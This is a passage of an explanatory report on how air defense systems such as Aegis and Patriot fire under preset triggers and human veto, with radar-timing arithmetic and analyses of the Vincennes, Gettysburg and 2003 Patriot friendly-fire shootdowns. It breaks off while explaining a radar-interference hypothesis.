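# Preset triggers that hand authority from humans to automated defense systems

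## What is a preset trigger, and why give one to a weapon?

A preset trigger is a condition, set in advance, that lets a machine act without a further human decision once the condition is met. A land mine has one of the simplest triggers. After a soldier arms and buries the mine, enough weight sets it off. Air defense triggers are more complex. Radars on a ship or base measure the speed, height and heading of the objects around it, and a computer compares these measurements with stored values. If an object matches and the settings allow it, the system fires a missile or gun at the object. Militaries call firing a weapon at a particular target an engagement.

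These weapons are common and have existed for years. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had fielded or were developing defenses able to fire this way under human supervision. These defenses include the American Aegis system on warships, the land-based Patriot, guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells, and devices on armored vehicles that knock out incoming missiles. Almost all of them protect vehicles or bases with people inside, and they shoot at missiles, rockets and aircraft, not at people, though accounts conflict about one South Korean sentry gun.

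The US Department of Defense counts such defenses as autonomous weapons. Its definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, "once activated", can choose and fire at targets without further human input. It expressly includes systems that an operator can override.

### Enabling, firing criteria and the rule for silence

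The phrase "once activated" leaves out that someone has to activate the system, and that what happens afterwards depends on two other settings, which people often confuse with activation.

- Enabling is the earlier human act of putting a system into a mode in which its trigger is live. An officer turns a key, flips a switch or loads a rule.
- The firing criteria are the stored conditions that an object must meet before the weapon fires within that mode. They might specify a minimum speed, a maximum height, or the lack of a friendly reply.
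- The rule for silence settles what happens when an object meets the criteria and no person responds. Either the weapon fires or it holds.

*Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) includes a sample rule from the Ship Self-Defense System, which links the radars, missiles, guns and decoys of US aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. The Navy calls such a stored rule a doctrine statement. For the ship's short-range missile, the firing criteria require an air track (the system's running record of one detected object) that comes from radar, moves at 500 knots or more, is identified as "unknown", and has given one invalid answer to IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A separate line, "automation level", sets the rule for silence, which is what the system does if the operator doesn't respond. It reads "auto"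 for the missile and the gun but "semi-auto" for the decoys, which is a little odd because it means that, in this sample, only the harmless response needs a person's approval. Operators enable the statement by assigning it to a sector around the ship and making it active.

On most fielded systems, then, a person enables the automatic mode, and the weapon fires when an object meets the preset criteria. The person hands over authority by enabling the mode, perhaps hours before the weapon fires and without knowing which object will meet the criteria.

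In a different and rarer design, crossing the threshold itself switches the mode. For example, a ship might need human approval for every shot until its radar counts ten inbound objects, and then the requirement would lapse without anyone touching a control. Stock market circuit breakers are closer to this design, since a large enough price fall automatically halts trading across the whole market.

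Confusing enabling a weapon with firing it has killed people. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recounts how an American officer in 2003 ordered Patriot launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were already in automatic mode, so the order amounted to an order to fire.

### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

In manual mode, an operator reads the radar picture, picks a target and fires. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and sorts radar contacts and recommends a shot, but a person must authorize each firing. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it.

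Semi-automatic and automatic modes can use the same radar, missile and criteria. They differ in what happens when the operator does not act, whether from distraction, uncertainty or lack of time. In semi-automatic mode the weapon does not fire, and in automatic mode it does. An operator's delay can therefore make a semi-automatic system fire too late or let an automatic one fire too soon.

A person supervising a weapon in automatic mode has veto control, which means the weapon fires unless the person stops it. Much of the literature describes the same distinction in terms of a loop. A person is "in the loop" when the weapon needs approval to fire, "on the loop" when the person can only interrupt it, and "out of the loop" when nobody can monitor or interrupt it. Scharre and Horowitz, who use these terms, concede that supervisors on the loop may not prevent a mistaken engagement, though they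 can shut the system down afterwards. Such a veto might come too late for the first aircraft but still save a second. Patriot crews have one more chance to intervene, because they can abort a missile in flight.

The mode is a choice, not a fixed property of the hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself under supervision, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that its operators still made the final decision on each target.

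American policy leaves that choice fairly open. No rule requires a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials and commentators often cite one. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems for local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt if they target objects and not people. Just Security reported that in 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

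### Command by veto

Navies were using veto control between human officers well before Aegis went to sea. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article for the Australian Army's journal, dates the practice to between the Second World War and the 1950s. Until then a captain could follow events from the bridge, sleep a few meters away and make the important decisions in person. Radar brought in more information than anyone could combine on a bridge, so navies moved that work to an operations room. Aircraft and guided weapons then left so little time for decisions that a captain would have had to be available and informed around the clock, which no one could sustain.

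Captains therefore delegate to a trained warfare officer, who carries out an agreed set of responses while the captain is in the room or on a voice circuit. The officer may assume the captain's approval unless the captain countermands or changes the action. Australians call this command by veto; the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and allied manuals call it command by negation. The captain remains accountable throughout. Captains use it for defense and routine procedure, where delay can lose the ship. They don't delegate the launch of long-range strike missiles, because an attack on a distant fixed target rarely has to happen within seconds.

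Treating silence as consent is a way to cope with too little time, and it works the same way whether authority is delegated to a lieutenant or a computer. On Australia's Aegis destroyers, a crew member sets the system in advance either to fire or to recommend firing when a threat meets certain parameters. If it is set to fire, it does so unless someone watching intervenes.

The parallel is limited because command by veto depends on what the article describes as a shared tactical understanding between captain and delegate. A warfare officer can hold fire and ask when an object fits the agreed response but looks wrong in some other way, while a stored rule applies only the criteria it contains. The naval precedent is decent evidence that consent by silence can be a responsible way to run a defense, but much weaker evidence that a computer is a suitable delegate.

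### How many seconds there are

The case for automatic mode rests on arithmetic. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything flying low and far away. From a height h, the horizon on a sphere of radius R lies at a distance of about √(2Rh). Air bends radar waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by using four thirds of the Earth's true radius, which gives 4.12 km times the square root of the height in meters. A radar can detect a missile once their two horizons meet, so the distances add:

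range in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

For an antenna 16 m above the water and a missile flying at 4 m, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (4 + 2), or about 25 km. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a US Navy training text, gives anti-ship missile speeds from Mach 0.9 to over Mach 2, or roughly 300 to 700 meters per second at sea level. The slower missile would cover the 25 km in about 82 seconds and the faster one in about 35.

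The crew doesn't get all of that. In *Missile Defense Problem*, Boord and Hoffman subtract the distance that the missile covers while the defending system reacts, then calculate where the interceptor meets it. In their example, the system takes 10 seconds to react, and the interceptor then needs another 76 seconds to reach a missile that flies as fast as it does. The table applies the same method to low-flying missiles, with a 10-second reaction and an interceptor that averages 700 meters per second. The last column adds 15 seconds for a manual decision, the typical figure that Prengaman and colleagues give.

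| Incoming missile | Comes into view at | Time to impact | Interception, no human decision | Interception, 15 s for a human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 24.7 km | 82 s | 15.2 km from the ship | 12.1 km |
| 700 m/s | 24.7 km | 35 s | 8.9 km | 3.6 km |
| 926 m/s, the case in Prengaman and colleagues | 18.5 km | 20 s | 4.0 km | None; the missile has already hit |

Against the slow missile, a crew loses about three kilometers by waiting for a human decision, and might well accept that. Against a missile flying at 700 meters per second, the crew can still intercept but has only about five seconds to notice a miss and try again. That matters because one shot is seldom enough. If a single engagement succeeds with probability p, then at least one of M independent engagements succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. At p = 0.8, one shot leaves a one in five chance of a hit on the ship,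 and three shots leave less than one in a hundred. Prengaman and colleagues conclude that a ship typically needs room for three engagements per missile, counting decoys as well as weapons.

These figures are rough and mostly optimistic for the defender. They assume that the radar detects the missile the moment it clears the horizon, but a rotating antenna may need several sweeps, each lasting seconds, to confirm a detection. Layers of damp air over the sea can also lengthen or shorten detection ranges. A taller mast helps only a little, because range grows with the square root of height. Doubling the antenna's height to 32 m adds less than ten seconds of warning against the faster missile. A radar on an aircraft adds far more, so automation isn't the only remedy for short warning, but a ship on its own may have no aircraft available.

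By the same formula, an aircraft at 10,000 m comes over the horizon at more than 400 km, and at airliner speed it needs close to half an hour to arrive. Limited radar power usually shortens that warning, but a person still has minutes to think. Lack of time therefore justifies automatic fire against sea-skimming missiles and barrages of rockets, but not against everything that meets the criteria. The engineers knew that automation had a drawback, which Prengaman and colleagues describe as the chance of a false engagement with little or no time for anyone to intervene.

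### What the trigger responds to

A preset trigger responds to tracks, which a computer infers from radar. The computer links successive echoes that could have come from one moving object and keeps updating the object's estimated position, height and speed. Waves, coastlines and enemy jamming can produce a track where there is no object. A ship's own sensors can also create a false track when two of them plot the same missile in slightly different places and the computer counts it twice.

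The system then sorts the track using its classification criteria, which are the stored speeds, heights, flight paths and signals that distinguish, say, a cruise missile from an airliner. These criteria work best over open ocean. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, Ousborne warned in 1993 that dense commercial traffic near a coast makes it hard to tell hostile, neutral and friendly tracks apart. Ousborne still wanted operators to manage the weapons through rules written beforehand, because they could not react to each threat in real time.

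A valid IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply proves little, since neutral aircraft don't carry the military codes and a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. The sample rule from the Ship Self-Defense System required only an identity of "unknown", so a missile could launch without anyone establishing that the object was hostile.

The rules of engagement, the orders on when and against what a force may fire, govern all of this. Commanders write them for people, in terms such as hostile intent, which radar cannot measure. Engineers on a NATO design study of the late 1980s planned for "automated rules of engagement", but that phrase leaves out the hard step, in which somebody has to turn an order about intent into numbers for speed, height and distance.

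How far a preset trigger remains under human control depends on who sets its numbers, who may change them later, and whether the system can influence what fires it. A duplicate track is a small example of such influence, because the ship's own equipment creates the object that its trigger then tests.

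## How do automatic modes work on warships?

Aegis is the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers and on the ships of several allies. Its engineers wanted it to handle air defense from the first radar echo to the interception. The crew chooses settings that determine how much of that sequence runs automatically.

### One track, from radar to launcher

The slower missile in the table above comes over the horizon about 25 km from the ship and hits about 82 seconds later.

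The ship's main radar, the SPY, detects the target. Its antennas are flat panels fixed to the superstructure. They steer their beams electronically, so the radar can recheck a new echo without waiting for an antenna to rotate. According to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper written at the US Naval War College, the radar can search, track and guide missiles at the same time, and follow more than 100 targets. Once several echoes fit a single path, the computer opens a track.

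Other ships may add to that track. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an article from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that conceived the system, describes a network in which ships and radar aircraft pool their raw measurements. Each ship can use the pooled data as if its own radar had produced them, and can fire at a target its own radar has never detected. The network also pools IFF replies. But every ship contributes its false tracks too. A false-track rate that is acceptable on one ship is often too high for a network, so the engineers had to add more filtering.

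A part of Aegis called Command and Decision then compares the track with stored rules and labels it as, say, friendly, unknown or hostile. Operators can also enter or change the label by hand. The missile in this example gives no IFF reply and is flying low, fast and straight at the ship. Another part, the Weapons Control System, selects a weapon and calculates when an interceptor would have to launch and what path it would have to take.

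All the steps before launch can run without a person, and in automatic mode the ship also launches the interceptor without one. The ship then steers the interceptor by radio for most of the flight. Near the end, it points a radar beam at the target so that the interceptor can home in on the reflection.

### What a doctrine statement contains

The stored rules are the doctrine statements described earlier. Montgomery, drawing on a 1987 article by the engineer John Gersh, explains that they have an if-then form. The "if" part can cover:

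- where the object is (range, bearing and altitude)
- how it is moving (course, speed, whether it is approaching, and how close it will come to the ship)
- what identity the system has given it, and how it answered IFF
- whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water

Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of the threats it is likely to meet in the region it is heading to. Aegis operators write doctrine statements for those threats and load them at a console. They are supposed to revise the statements when the ship moves to another region. A Navy specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, likewise describes people inserting doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions to threats".

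Some statements only determine a track's identity. In the pooled network, one designated ship can enter an identification rule that every other ship then applies. The rule can use a track's speed, its IFF replies, and its position relative to borders and airways. Other statements also control the weapons. The values used on operational ships are secret, but a weapons rule in plain words might look like this:

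In this invented example, the system assigns two missiles to an air track and fires unless an operator orders a hold. It does so only if the track meets all of these conditions: it comes from the ship's own radar; it is east of the ship and within 15 nautical miles; it is flying below 300 feet and faster than 450 knots; its course will bring it within one mile of the ship; its identity is "unknown" or "hostile"; and it has failed to answer two IFF queries correctly.

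If the missile in the example comes from the east, it meets every condition almost as soon as the radar confirms its track. A US Navy jet flying low and fast toward the ship with a dead transponder would meet them too. The conditions are reasonable, but the rule includes nothing about whether a nearby carrier is expecting aircraft back, which everyone in the operations room ought to know.

### Semi-Auto, Auto SM and Auto-Special

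The last line of the rule determines whether the system is semi-automatic or automatic. Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's autonomy policy, gives the best-known public account of the Aegis settings in *Army of None* (2018). Scharre lists three modes besides manual control. In Semi-Auto, the system does part of the preparation for a shot, and a person has to fire. Auto SM automates more of the preparation but still requires a person to act before a missile launches, so it is semi-automatic despite its name. Only Auto-Special is automatic, meaning the ship can fire if no one intervenes.

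The Fire Inhibit Switch is a separate physical switch, operated with a key, that enables or disables the missile launcher. When the key is in the off position, no missile can launch, whatever the doctrine statements contain. For automatic missile fire, people must first activate an Auto-Special statement and turn the key.

Based on interviews with people who had run Aegis, Montgomery wrote in 2019 that the Navy did not in practice let the system fire without a person's approval, and gave two reasons. The first was responsibility, since officers expect a human, specifically the captain, to make the decision to kill. The second was that operators distrusted the system, because they did not fully understand how several doctrine statements interact when active together, and they knew that radars near a coast can show false objects and miss real ones. The paper names only one officer as a source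 for this, a former air defense instructor, so it is weak evidence about the fleet as a whole.

Montgomery considers the practice dangerous. The paper opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer USS Nitze in the South China Sea. With its key turned off, the ship needs an operator's permission to fire, and supersonic missiles hit it less than five seconds after the alarm. The story alone isn't proof, but the arithmetic in the previous section supports it for the fastest missiles. The story also explains the caution, since in peacetime one missile fired by mistake near a Chinese base could start the war that the patrol was meant to prevent.

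### Two systems closer to the ship

Aegis can defend a whole group of ships. The Ship Self-Defense System protects only the ship that carries it, at short range, and its designers treated automatic operation as a basic requirement.

Its most distinctive feature is a running score for how likely each track is to be real. Prengaman and colleagues define the score as the base-10 logarithm of the average number of hours between false tracks of that quality, so a score of 3 means one false track in a thousand hours. If a radar produces one false track every 24 hours, a new track of the same quality starts at log₁₀ 24, or 1.38. Each further detection raises the score and each miss lowers it. The system orders an engagement when the score reaches the threshold for that weapon and the track meets the other criteria in the doctrine statement. If a track looks dangerous but scores too low, the system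 points a more precise radar at it, and the score then usually rises very quickly.

Officers set the threshold within limits fixed in the software. The threshold mattered to the engineers for a practical reason. They warned that if the system fired at nothing, its commander would immediately lose confidence in it and the ship might not use automatic modes at all. Montgomery later described much the same problem on Aegis ships.

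The system did well in tests. In one, a layer of air over the sea trapped the radar beams, and echoes from several hundred miles away appeared to come from nearby. The system still carried targets from detection to engagement automatically. Later it ran in fully automatic mode on an unmanned test ship, against supersonic targets. These trials used drones on a test range, so they are little evidence of how well the system can tell airliners from attackers in crowded airspace.

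The Phalanx gun is a simpler system, a six-barreled 20 mm cannon under a white dome with its own search and tracking radars. Once a sailor enables its automatic mode, it searches for incoming objects, evaluates them, fires, and corrects its aim by tracking both its bullets and the target. In a Carnegie Council talk about the book *Army of None*, Scharre says the criteria are certain altitudes, speeds and radar signatures, and that ships don't sail with this mode on in peacetime.

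Phalanx has no built-in identification friend or foe (IFF) system, so it classifies an object only by the object's motion and radar return. In 1991, a Phalanx fired at a friendly ship's decoys. The gun's short range limits the damage from such errors but leaves almost no time for a human to veto an engagement. It is effective to roughly 1.5 km, a distance a missile crosses in five seconds at 300 meters per second and in about two seconds at 700.

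### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. People made the decision to fire, though the case often comes up in debates about autonomous weapons. The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the event from interviews and data recorded by Aegis. The launch required action by both Captain Will Rogers, who gave permission to fire and turned the firing key, and another officer, who launched two missiles from a console.

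The airliner took off for Dubai at 10:17 a.m. from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield that military aircraft also used. Vincennes was already in a gun battle with Iranian boats. It fired its missiles at 10:24. Investigators estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to shoot. That is far more time than a sea-skimming missile allows, but it was not much for a captain who was also fighting the boats.

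The recorded data showed the aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet at some 380 knots and giving a civilian IFF reply, but the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving toward them and speeding up. One operator had reported a military IFF code. The investigators thought that his equipment was probably still set to the distance of the airfield and had picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. After that report, crew members seem to have fitted what they saw to the attack they expected, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment".

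The displays made it hard to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The large screens showed its position but not its altitude, so an operator had to read figures from a smaller display and compare them over time. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended changing this. Later analysts have suggested that a change of track number may also have caused errors. The system had given the airliner a new number and assigned the old one to a different aircraft, so anyone who typed in the old number may have read the altitude of a plane that really was descending.

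The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. They added that Captain Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

### USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

Thirty-six years later, another cruiser of the same class shot down an American jet. USS Gettysburg was directing air defense for the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking ships. Soon afterward, TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* noted that Gettysburg had far better sensors and networking than Vincennes had, which made the error harder to understand. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, explained much of the error. It found that some of that equipment wasn't working properly and that the people relying on it didn't know.

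The strike group had bombed Yemen that evening, and the Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes a US official as saying that the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. Gettysburg also fired on two jets as they returned to the carrier. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) puts both launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time on December 21, which was early on December 22 in the Red Sea.

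The first missile hit an F/A-18F Super Hornet that had been refueling other aircraft. Its two crew members watched the missile turn toward them and ejected just in time. The second missile chased another Super Hornet, which had recently refueled from the first jet, and passed one or two plane-lengths behind it. Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire, and no one died in the incident.

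On the ship, the crew had taken the jets for Houthi cruise missiles. They thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the system carried the two jets as "unknown" when it should have had them as "friendly". TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the most detailed account of the technical faults:

- IFF failed intermittently. Sometimes it displayed old information, and sometimes the replies did not match up with the tracks in the pooled network.
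- Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. Air Force Times adds that it had been down for about three hours earlier that evening.
- The crew had reduced the coverage of the SPY radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the launches.
- The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

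A Navy official told reporters that the IFF fault existed "across the board", not just on Gettysburg. Another said more than $55 million had been spent on Aegis fixes since the incident.

Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning the strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not speak up firmly enough when something looked wrong. After the first launch, someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but the strike group's watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

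Neither the Navy's summary nor these press accounts name the Aegis mode, and the Navy redacted much of the investigation before releasing it. There is little doubt, however, that the captain decided to fire. The investigators found his "decision to shoot" wrong given all the information available, and they would be unlikely to describe a launch that nobody ordered that way. The crew also targeted a third jet and then held fire, which suggests a mode in which each shot needed approval.

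### Would an automatic mode have held fire?

The Vincennes incident is the strongest case for automation. The ship's computer had the correct altitude, speed and IFF reply, but people under stress made errors as they read, relayed and interpreted the data. A rule that used the altitude data directly could not have treated a climb as a dive. Montgomery argues more broadly that in a fight lasting seconds, a machine might distinguish attackers from bystanders better than a frightened crew could.

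On USS Gettysburg, the problem extended to the data. The system listed the jets as "unknown", and a stored rule would have tested that same label. Automation can remove mistakes that people make after reading the screen, but not errors already in the displayed data, whether they came from a faulty sensor or a tired operator.

A rough test can use the sample rule for the Ship Self-Defense System's short-range missile, quoted in the previous section. Because that rule belongs to a different system, the table can only illustrate how much depends on particular numbers.

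| Condition in the sample rule | Iran Air 655 | The Super Hornet that Gettysburg hit |
|---|---|---|
| Air track from radar | Met | Met |
| Identity "unknown" | Met, or worse; the crew thought it was an F-14 | Met |
| One invalid reply to a military IFF query | Probably met, if no reply counts as invalid | Possibly met, given the faults on the ship |
| Speed of 500 knots or more | Not met; about 380 knots | Almost certainly not met; it was coming in to land |

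An automatic system following this rule would probably have spared both aircraft, but only its speed condition clearly protects either of them. That protection disappears once the ship has to stop slower threats. Propeller-driven attack drones like those the Houthis use fly at roughly 100 knots, so a rule that covers them must set its minimum speed below that of nearly every airplane. A rule meant to stop an attacking fighter in 1988 would also have had to cover aircraft flying at 380 knots.

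An altitude limit could replace some of the lost protection. A ceiling of 300 feet, as in the invented example, would have easily excluded the airliner. It would protect carrier jets less, because they have to descend through any ceiling to land. A rule that excluded the carrier's approach path would work better for them, but an enemy who learned of that gap could send missiles through it.

The Gettysburg crew's handling of the third jet is also evidence against automation. They had already fired twice but stopped before a third shot. An automatic rule that matched the first two jets would very likely have matched the third, and the system would have kept firing until someone intervened or the faulty data changed.

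Still, a person in the loop is a useful check only if that person has information the system lacks, or at least doubts the system's output. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators faulted Gettysburg's crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. If operators accept whatever identity the screen shows, semi-automatic mode protects friendly aircraft little better than automatic mode does, and it is slower. The two shootdowns therefore don't settle which mode is safer. Automation could have helped on Vincennes, where the data were good and people misread them, but it would probably have been no safer, and perhaps worse, on Gettysburg, where the data were bad.

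### Automatic fire in the Red Sea

In the Red Sea campaign that began in late 2023, warships faced the kind of pressure that automatic modes are meant for. Houthi attacks at times left sailors "just seconds to make decisions", Fortune (2024) reported after the Gettysburg incident. A Navy official quoted by TWZ said that more than 30 US surface warships took part in sustained combat, and that the fighting exposed faults in the Aegis software that put crews at risk.

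The clearest public sign of automatic fire involves the Phalanx gun. In January 2024, CNN reported that the destroyer USS Gravely had used it against a Houthi cruise missile that came within about a mile. At that distance a person would have had only a few seconds to approve the shot, so the gun was probably in automatic mode, though the Navy did not announce this.

It is unclear from the known errors how often ships used automatic modes to fire longer-range missiles. In February 2024 a German warship mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone. Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned, but doesn't say which firing mode the ship used. Scharre says crews keep automatic modes for wartime, so some ships may have used Auto-Special in the Red Sea. However, the Gettysburg findings suggest that at least one Aegis cruiser still left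 the decision to its captain hours after a real missile attack on its strike group.

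## What went wrong when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft?

After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army came to rely on the automatic mode of Patriot, its land-based missile defense system, whereas Aegis captains seem to have reserved their most automatic settings for emergencies. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly jets and killed three airmen. Militaries call this fratricide, or friendly fire.

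A Patriot battery, or fire unit, has a radar, several launchers and a van from which two soldiers run the engagement. A battalion headquarters directs several batteries from its own control center. In every mode, the battery's computer classifies the objects its radar tracks, for example as aircraft or as ballistic missiles, which fall in an arc after a rocket launches them upward. In automatic mode, the computer also fires. People often confuse these two jobs. Wrong classification contributed to both shootdowns, but there is good evidence in only one case that the computer fired before anyone had decided to shoot.

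### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry. The inquiry board had the jet's data recorder and statements from both British and American witnesses. It reconstructed these steps:

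1. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar began tracking the Tornado.
2. The computer matched the track to its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which is a missile that homes in on a radar's emissions. The screen showed one coming directly at the battery.
3. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply.
4. The crew launched in self-defense, as its rules of engagement allowed.

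The Patriot system automatically classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, using very broad criteria. The criteria were meant to cover the many such missiles available around the world, but the board thought they should have started from what Iraq was known to have. An anti-radiation missile descends toward the radar and doesn't answer IFF. The Tornado did the same, although it was following the published speed and height for returning to base. That procedure didn't allow for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

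The Tornado didn't respond because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the equipment before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft without working IFF, but it couldn't help a crew who thought theirs was working. The battery could send encrypted queries but lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted check that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although they would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set.

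The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognize a friendly jet with broken IFF. It called the battery's situation "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The term does not indicate whether a person or the machine fired.

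According to the board, human operators decided to fire. They had about a minute, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their drills used generic threats and included little practice in spotting false alarms.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a much shorter decision time of less than 10 seconds. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Army's own study of the human errors in both shootdowns. Perhaps the minute is counted from when the track first appeared and the 10 seconds from when the computer classified it, but that is a guess. A crew could have radioed the neighboring battery if it had a minute, but could do little more than read the screen in 10 seconds.

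The board did not name the firing mode either. Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and his later account implies that Patriots were already using it when the Tornado was shot down. But he also says the batteries in the F/A-18 case were in automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles. A crew might therefore still have had to approve a shot at an anti-radiation missile, which would fit the British account.

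US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and disciplined no one. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), CENTCOM officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The RAF board, by contrast, listed eight contributory factors, five of which concern how the Army had programmed, equipped, trained or instructed the battery. A British board had some reason to look hard at the American side, but it also faulted the RAF's own equipment and its misleading instructions on flying without IFF.

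### Launchers on standby

Within days, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, and the pilot fired at it. UPI (2003) reported that the attack disabled the Patriot system, and FlightGlobal (2004) identified the radar as the target. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel that studied Patriot's performance in the war, said the battery was mistaken for an enemy missile site. Like the crew that shot down the Tornado, the pilot had a warning of an attack and little time to check it. These accounts don't establish whether the battery would have fired at the F-16.

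After the Tornado's loss, commanders were wary of automatic fire and wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before any launch. Semi-automatic mode would have given them one, but Hawley considers it too slow and too demanding for ballistic missile defense. So the batteries stayed in automatic mode and put their launchers on standby. The computer could then prepare an engagement but could not fire, much as when the key on an Aegis ship is off.

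Because of the workaround, the ordinary command to bring launchers to ready became the last human step before a launch if the computer already had a target. Nothing in the command's wording indicated this.

### The F/A-18

On April 2, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, heading back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. According to Hawley, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which led to the misunderstood order mentioned earlier. The tactical director at the battalion's control center said, "Bring your launchers to ready," either not knowing or forgetting under pressure that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

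The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that destroys its target by colliding with it. A PAC-3 turns on its own seeker as it nears the target. This time the seeker found no ballistic missile, and the interceptor homed in on an F/A-18, killing the pilot. Hawley has never believed the launch crew knew for certain what the missile had hit.

CENTCOM gave a different account in a summary released more than 20 months later. As The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the control center, which assigned the jet a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also mistook it for a missile and concluded that it was heading toward the battery and the troops it was defending. The agreement between the batteries made everyone "increasingly confident", and the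 center ordered a launch.

| | CENTCOM's summary, as reported by The Washington Post | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What the operators took for a missile | The jet itself | A false track, which investigators later traced to radar interference |
| What the control center ordered | The launch of two missiles | Launchers to ready, as a preparation |
| What set off the launch | The order to launch | The automatic mode, once a launcher was ready |
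| Discipline | None | An Army board recommended a reprimand |

The difference over discipline is the easiest to reconcile, because commanders can decide against a punishment that a board recommends. The two versions of the order might also be compatible if CENTCOM described the order's effect and Hawley described its wording. Otherwise they conflict on the central point, which is whether anyone decided to shoot. In CENTCOM's version, people made that decision after their equipment misled them, while in Hawley's, a mistaken belief led to an automatic launch before anyone had decided.

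Hawley's version is more convincing, though he was not there and published it 14 years later. He worked from the inquiry papers and spoke to investigators, and his account explains why the board wanted to reprimand the director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. If the director had deliberately ordered the launch of two missiles, the order would have been the more obvious thing to blame him for.

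### Where the missile on the screen came from

CENTCOM's summary did not explain how anyone could mistake a jet for a much faster missile. In 2004, Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggested that Patriot radars had confused one another. Postol, a professor at MIT, considered two similar radars that track one aircraft while operating in the same mode. Each measures distance by timing how long its pulse takes to return. If a pulse from the neighboring radar also bounces off the aircraft and arrives slightly later, the radar may treat that echo as its own and show a second object farther away:

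extra distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

The radar divides by two because it calculates range as if its pulse had traveled out and back. In Postol's example, a delay of a tenth of a millisecond puts the "ghost" 15 km beyond the aircraft.

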